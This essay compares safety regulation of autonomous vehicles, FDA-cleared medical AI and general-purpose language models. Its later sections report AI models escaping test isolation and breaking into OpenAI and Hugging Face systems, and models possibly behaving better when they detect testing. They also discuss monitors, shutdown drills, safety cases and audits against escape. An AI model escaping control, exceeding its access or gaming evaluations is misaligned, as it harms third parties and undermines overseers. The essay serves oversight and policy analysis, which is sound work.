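ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Of the older car standards, ISO 26262 addresses faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 addresses harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A detector that misses pedestrians at dusk falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to include safety requirements for the model, data quality, error analysis and monitoring after release. Learning assurance in aviation covers much the same topics.

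Both documents help a company organise its evidence and an assessor notice what is missing, but neither sets the level of safety a system must reach, so somebody else has to decide it.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

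Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them.

Cruise met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on Cruise's behalf, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they never pointed out the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later the company halted driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending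 more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Requiring approval beforehand on the basis of road testing almost certainly wouldn't have prevented the injury. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so the chance that they would already have had such a collision was between 5% and 39%. Ruling out a risk of this size by driving would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles.

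A reviewer with a safety case might have done better by asking what the car does if somebody may be underneath it. That question is obvious and requires no knowledge of neural networks, but it is uncertain whether a reviewer would have asked it before October 2023.

Correction afterwards worked in one sense, because no Cruise car did this to anyone else. But the fines were very small compared with what General Motors had already spent, and the federal recall came after Cruise had taken its fleet off the road. California stopped the cars by suspending a permit, which it could do only because it had required one. Officials also depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened.

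### Waymo and the school buses

Critics of self-certification have a harder case to make against Waymo, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the company has had trouble correcting particular faults. After its taxis drove past stopped school buses with their lights flashing, Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the violations continued.

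NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the agency's finding that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. The rate of violations may still have fallen, because the fleet was growing so quickly that it probably drove further in the year after the fix than in all the years before it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

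In June 2026 Waymo similarly recalled nearly 4,000 taxis that might drive past closed freeway ramps into construction sites (Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days before, California had barred the company from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and knew of no injuries from it.

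These cases count partly in favour of the American system, because authorities acted on near misses before anyone was hurt. They also count against it, because a correction to a trained network is harder to verify than a correction to a rule written by a programmer. Engineers can find the faulty line in a written rule, change it and show that the fault has gone. With a trained network, they can add pictures of school buses and retrain, but they learn how well this worked only from more tests and more encounters with real buses. Regulators should therefore expect evidence that the recall of a learned component worked before they close the file.

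### Clearance by resemblance

Medical devices in the United States need the FDA's permission before sale, unless their risk is low enough for an exemption. The strictest route, premarket approval, requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence. More than nine in ten AI devices have gone through an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

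For the network that detects collapsed lungs, the predicate might be a competitor's network for the same task. The maker would compare the two on accuracy and speed. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can request a "De Novo" review, and a device that passes can serve as the predicate for later ones.

The August 2026 census lists 1,357 AI devices, so the route has not kept learned components out of hospitals. Its weakness is that small losses in performance can add up over successive comparisons. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, five generations could lower the share of collapsed lungs found from 95% to 85%. The FDA doesn't apply a fixed margin like this, but nothing in the comparison itself requires checking the latest device against the first. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the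 chains of predicates behind AI devices and found that more than a third had come from predicates without machine learning.

Devices also seem more likely to be recalled if their predicates were. In 2023, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied the most serious class of recalls for devices of all kinds. They found that devices whose predicates had suffered such a recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Some of this difference may be due to riskier types of product rather than the method of clearance, but reviewers should still take a predicate's recall history into account.

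### Approving updates in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is slow for a network retrained several times a year. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA may approve changes ahead of time through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the permitted changes, how the maker will retrain the network and test the changes, and the benefits and risks of the changes.

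Suppose the X-ray network is cleared for adults and for three makes of scanner. Its plan lets the maker add another scanner if the retrained network's detection rate for collapsed lungs on that scanner has a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit of at least 90%. The maker collects 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs from a fourth scanner, and the network finds 190, or 95%. The lower limit is about 91%, so the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the network had found 184, or 92%, the lower limit would have been about 87% and hospitals would have had to keep the old version.

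Offering the network for newborns would change who the device is for, so the maker would need a new submission even if the network scored 99% on them. A newborn's chest looks different, a missed finding has different consequences, and the plan covers neither difference. The maker would also need a new submission for the network to clear X-rays without a doctor looking at them.

This is a sensible way to handle updates, which are a problem for drug-style trials, and it does not require understanding the network's weights. But it relies more on the maker, who runs the test and decides whether the network passed. Within the plan's limits, the FDA has in effect introduced self-certification. As with the runway detector, the maker would need new test pictures for later versions.

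### What recalls reveal about medical AI

In 2025, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these recalls, and about 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. In their review of 691 devices, Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls affecting 40 devices and 489 adverse events involving 36, including 30 injuries and one death.

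One death among hundreds of devices is little reassurance, because the count depends on somebody noticing. Suppose a group of hospitals runs 100,000 chest X-rays a year through the network, one in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, and the network misses 5% of those, or 50 patients a year. Ten such groups would have about 500 missed patients, more than all the adverse events Lin and colleagues found for 691 devices. Hardly any of those misses would lead to a report, because a device hasn't malfunctioned if it misses the 5% of cases its label says it will.

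The early recalls suggest that clearance lets through faults that a larger clinical test would have caught. Approval produces only the evidence that the approving body demands, and makers have rarely tested these devices on patient outcomes. As a result, driverless taxis, whose software needs no federal approval, have better evidence about injuries than most federally cleared medical AI.

### What early rules cost

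Prior approval can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people a delayed product would have saved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), an estimated 39,345 people died in American traffic in 2024. If driverless cars took over 1% of driving and had a death rate 80% below average, each year of delay would mean about 315 more deaths. If their death rate turned out to be 20% above average, releasing them would cause about 79 more deaths a year until someone noticed the higher rate. These figures favour release only if there is already good reason to expect the lower death rate.

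Rules written for an old design can also block a new one. Truckers in the United States have to put warning devices on the road around a broken-down truck, which a truck with nobody on board can't do. Reason (2026) calls the requirement a de facto ban on driverless trucks. The developer Aurora sought an exemption, was refused, sued, and got a temporary waiver in January 2026. Zoox, whose taxis have no manual controls, had to ask for exemptions from parts of eight standards before it could charge passengers. Headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver were on European roads for years before NHTSA allowed them in 2022.

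In each case the rule-makers wanted a result but specified a design. The truck rule would have done no harm if it had required that other drivers be able to see a stopped truck from a given distance. Regulators could easily make the same mistake with neural networks. If they had made neuron coverage compulsory in 2018, when it looked promising, they would have locked in a measure that later experiments discredited. These examples are a good argument against rules that prescribe a technique, but a much weaker one against requiring a safety case or a test on independent data.

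### When each model works

Correction afterwards works only if people can see the harm, trace it to the product and tolerate it while the maker learns. Liability and insurance depend on the same conditions, since people don't sue over an injury if they don't know that a product caused it. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Learned component | Is the harm visible? | Can people trace it? | Is it tolerable during learning? | Suitable control |
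|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi on streets like those it already serves | Yes, through crash reports and cameras | Yes, from the car's recordings | Yes, if it starts out no worse than human drivers | Declaration and recall, plus a permit that can be withdrawn |
| Network that reads X-rays | Often not | Only with the old images | For a short time and with doctors checking | Approval, an update plan and follow-up of patients |
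| Camera that stops a robot arm | Yes | Yes | No, since one miss can kill a worker | Approval, or a conventional scanner |
| Flight controller at level A | Yes | Usually | No | Approval |

The taxi belongs in the top row only while it drives on familiar streets. A state would be right to ask for a safety case before a company first drives its cars in snow.

The X-ray network is a difficult case because each mistake is bearable but most go unnoticed. Hospitals could find these mistakes by starting from patients in whom doctors diagnose a collapsed lung and checking whether the network had cleared an X-ray of the same chest a few days earlier. This would be much more efficient than having a radiologist reread a random 1% of the roughly 99,000 X-rays the network clears, which would find only about one missed patient every two years.

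## General-purpose models: certification without a fixed function

An X-ray network detects collapsed lungs and a runway detector finds runways, so engineers can ask what would happen if either performed badly. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have no single function. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or steer a robot, and its developer can't list everything customers will use it for.

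### Hazard analysis without a list of functions

The hazard assessment for the windshear system began with its functions and graded what would happen to the airplane if each one failed. An analyst who tries this with a language model has to start from a function as broad as "answers the user". If the model misreads a handwritten 1.0 as 10, the mistake is harmless in a family quiz score but could kill someone in a morphine dose. The failure therefore has no single severity from which to set an assurance level. The model also has no operational design domain, because users can type or photograph anything.

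The analyst could assume the worst use, but then every use would need level A evidence, even a quiz. A model can also be dangerous without failing in the usual sense, for example by giving a good chemistry lesson to someone planning a poisoning.

Harm can occur even before there is a finished product to assess. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

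Some developers now start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could cause it, so they don't need a list of the model's uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But the method covers only the catastrophes that somebody has thought of, and it leaves out less severe errors, such as misreading a dose.

### Current models against the required failure rates

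In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

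*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

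If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The actual figure is 86%, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions. This helps testers, who can look for those questions, but it also makes asking the model again a poor check on its answer.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function needed at most once a year, each level limits how often the function may fail when called on.

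| Result or requirement | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Best model steering the simulated humanoid | 39,000 |
| Five best models on one easy question | 2,000–4,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | under 10,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | under 1,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | under 100 |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | under 10 |

A model's answer to a single easy question is reliable enough for level 1. But a model that steers a robot acts continuously, and for continuous use the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 allows fewer than one per 100,000 hours. A model that made one decision a minute and got 3% of them wrong would make 1.8 mistakes an hour, so the rest of the product would have to make all but about one in 180,000 of those mistakes harmless.

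Neither test measures danger directly. The robot test counts a dish left on the table as a failure, although it hurts nobody, and a robot that knocked someone over before fitting the part would still meet the stated condition for success. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. People who answered one question from each group, without tools, were right 91% of the time. The models are therefore not especially error-prone, but safety standards require far greater reliability than either people or models achieve on a single try.

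Perfect scores on a few trials are also weak evidence of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted the part in all ten attempts, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Model, product and organisation

An authority that wanted to certify the humanoid would first have to decide what to certify.

| Object | What the certifier examines | What the certificate leaves open |
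|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, and behaviour that carries over from one use to another | Whether a particular robot is safe |
| Product | The model together with its tools, robot and safeguards, for stated tasks | Other products that use the same model, and dangers during training |
| Organisation | How the company tests, releases, monitors and corrects its models | Whether any one model is safe |

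Aviation uses more than one of these. The FAA issues type certificates for designs, production certificates for factories and operating certificates for airlines.

The product is the easiest to certify by existing methods. Once a company offers the humanoid only for fitting parts at a conveyor, the robot has a function and a domain, and hazard analysis works again. An assessor would learn much less from the model alone. Anthropic's researchers found in earlier robot experiments that performance depended heavily on how the model was connected to the robot. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed, but the same kind of model could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained beforehand.

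*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, points out that language models also respond slowly, because computing a response takes time and the internet adds delay. A humanoid walking at one metre per second covers three metres while waiting three seconds for a response. It therefore needs a separate, fast safety system to stop it from hitting a worker, like the laser scanner on the robot arm. With such a scanner in place, certifiers could accept the model as they would any other component whose failures are contained.

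The product's certificate would hold only for the model version the assessor examined. If the robot maker rents the model over the internet, it needs a contract that keeps this version available, or it will have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

Certifying organisations avoids that problem, since procedures change less often than models. OpenAI's company-wide governance framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and covers the models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. An inspector can check whether a company follows its procedures without understanding the model's weights, but a company can follow good procedures and still train a bad model.

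Existing methods can cover a narrow product with a reliable fallback, so the argument for new standards is weakest for products. It is strongest for general-purpose models, because existing methods offer very little for a model that might break out of its test environment.

### A fragment of a safety case

Developers have borrowed the safety case to fill this gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides one into its scope, its objectives, the arguments and the evidence. For a training run in which agents write and run their own code, the objective might be that no agent causes serious damage outside the company's test computers. Three supporting claims could look like this:

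| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have no route to the internet | An agent can't attack what it can't reach | The company's strongest model tried to escape 300 times and failed every time |
| Monitors notice an escape quickly | Nobody will stop an escape that nobody has seen | Engineers staged 300 escapes, and monitors flagged 294 within a minute |
| The company can stop a run quickly | An agent that gets out has little time to do harm | In drills, all output stopped within 35 seconds of the order |

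OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the 35-second figure for the company's own system in November 2026. The other numbers are invented.

The figures in the table are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. By the rule of three, 300 failed escapes show only that fewer than about 1% of attempts succeed, so if 1,000 agents each tried once, up to ten could escape. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so if detection takes another minute, an agent that sends 100 requests a second could send 9,500 before it stops. The claims may also fail together, since an agent able to open a route might be able to keep the monitor from detecting it. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that a reviewer can raise these objections without knowing how the network works.

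In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet, after a research model gained limited access and the company paused its most advanced training for eleven days.

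These safety cases cover the training run, because training a general-purpose model is itself a hazard. The safety case for a driverless taxi doesn't, since the taxi can't hit anyone while its software is still being trained.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report bases its case on eight claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these particular models received, and tests of their behaviour. Each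 line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining the lines of evidence is reasonable if they are independent. Starting from even odds of hidden misalignment, four lines that each halved the odds would lower the probability to about 6%. If two of them shared a flaw and counted as one, it would be 11%. An obvious candidate for a shared flaw is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, which would distort both the latest results and the experience with earlier models. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a previous report and gave this as a reason to doubt how sensitive Anthropic's tests were.

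Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

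Limited capability is a valid safety argument. For example, a factory can approve a robot arm because it is too weak to injure anyone. The arm stays weak, but developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last, so this argument must be made again for every model and will eventually fail.

A finding of low risk may not hold for long. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

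### Auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more bluntly summarized part of the message as "police yourselves".

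The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

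The controls should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face.

However, the deadline for hiring the auditors oddly falls a month before the deadline for the standards, even though ISO/IEC's definition of an audit calls for requirements set beforehand. Each company will also write its own standards, so six auditors could apply six different sets. Until the companies agree on a common set, a favourable audit will mean only that a company met the standards it wrote for itself.

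### Grading audits by access

Audits also differ in how much the auditor can see. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest level is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. METR's work already involves a range of access. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each kind of access allows.

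| Access | Example | What the reviewer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal report | METR's October review | Whether the argument holds together |
| Internal models and unpublished data | METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026 | Whether the evidence supports the argument |
| A continuing presence inside the company | The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026 | Whether daily practice matches the documents |

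METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. This kind of access matters, as it did for the teams that searched a language model for a hidden objective.

Aviation's levels A to E grade the harm a failure could do and set the rigour accordingly, whereas Brundage's levels grade how much confidence an audit can give. Somebody still has to decide which audit level a model needs. That decision can't be based on severity when the model has no fixed use, but it might be based on capability, since METR's verdict depended on it. A company whose model crosses an early-warning threshold could owe the public a deeper audit than one whose model is far below it.

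### Can criteria grow out of practice?

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass the test. She still thinks outside evaluators can be valuable, but if they audit without agreed criteria, the public would be trusting a judgement it can't examine.

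In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticizes the auditor rather than the method, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The record doesn't suggest that METR approves whatever it receives. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but a developer with a veto can keep the worst review from appearing.

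The usual reply to Cotra is that criteria develop through practice. OpenAI proposes that governments establish safeguards that already have consensus, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours, for example, began as a rough calculation, and the FAA has kept it because experience with it was good.

Steamboats are a less encouraging precedent. Inspectors examined boilers without criteria for fourteen years from 1838, and those inspections did not produce a standard by themselves. The pressure test of 1852 came after public experiments whose results circulated widely. Audits may well produce criteria for AI too, but only if people outside the audited company can learn from them.

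At present they can learn rather little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR did publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Avoiding helping competitors is a legitimate reason to withhold evidence about how to train better models, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often a monitor fails.

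Auditors could start with that failure rate. The accord already asks companies to control unexpected access, and an auditor could stage 300 break-ins on a company's systems and count how many its monitors catch. If they caught all 300, the rule of three would put the miss rate for break-ins of that kind below about 1%. All six auditors could run the same test and publish the results without revealing how any company trains its models. Like the water-pressure test, it wouldn't require a theory of why failures happen. Staged break-ins would be easier to catch than real ones, because a capable model might try harder to stay hidden, so the auditors would have to let strong models design the break-ins and make them harder to catch each year.
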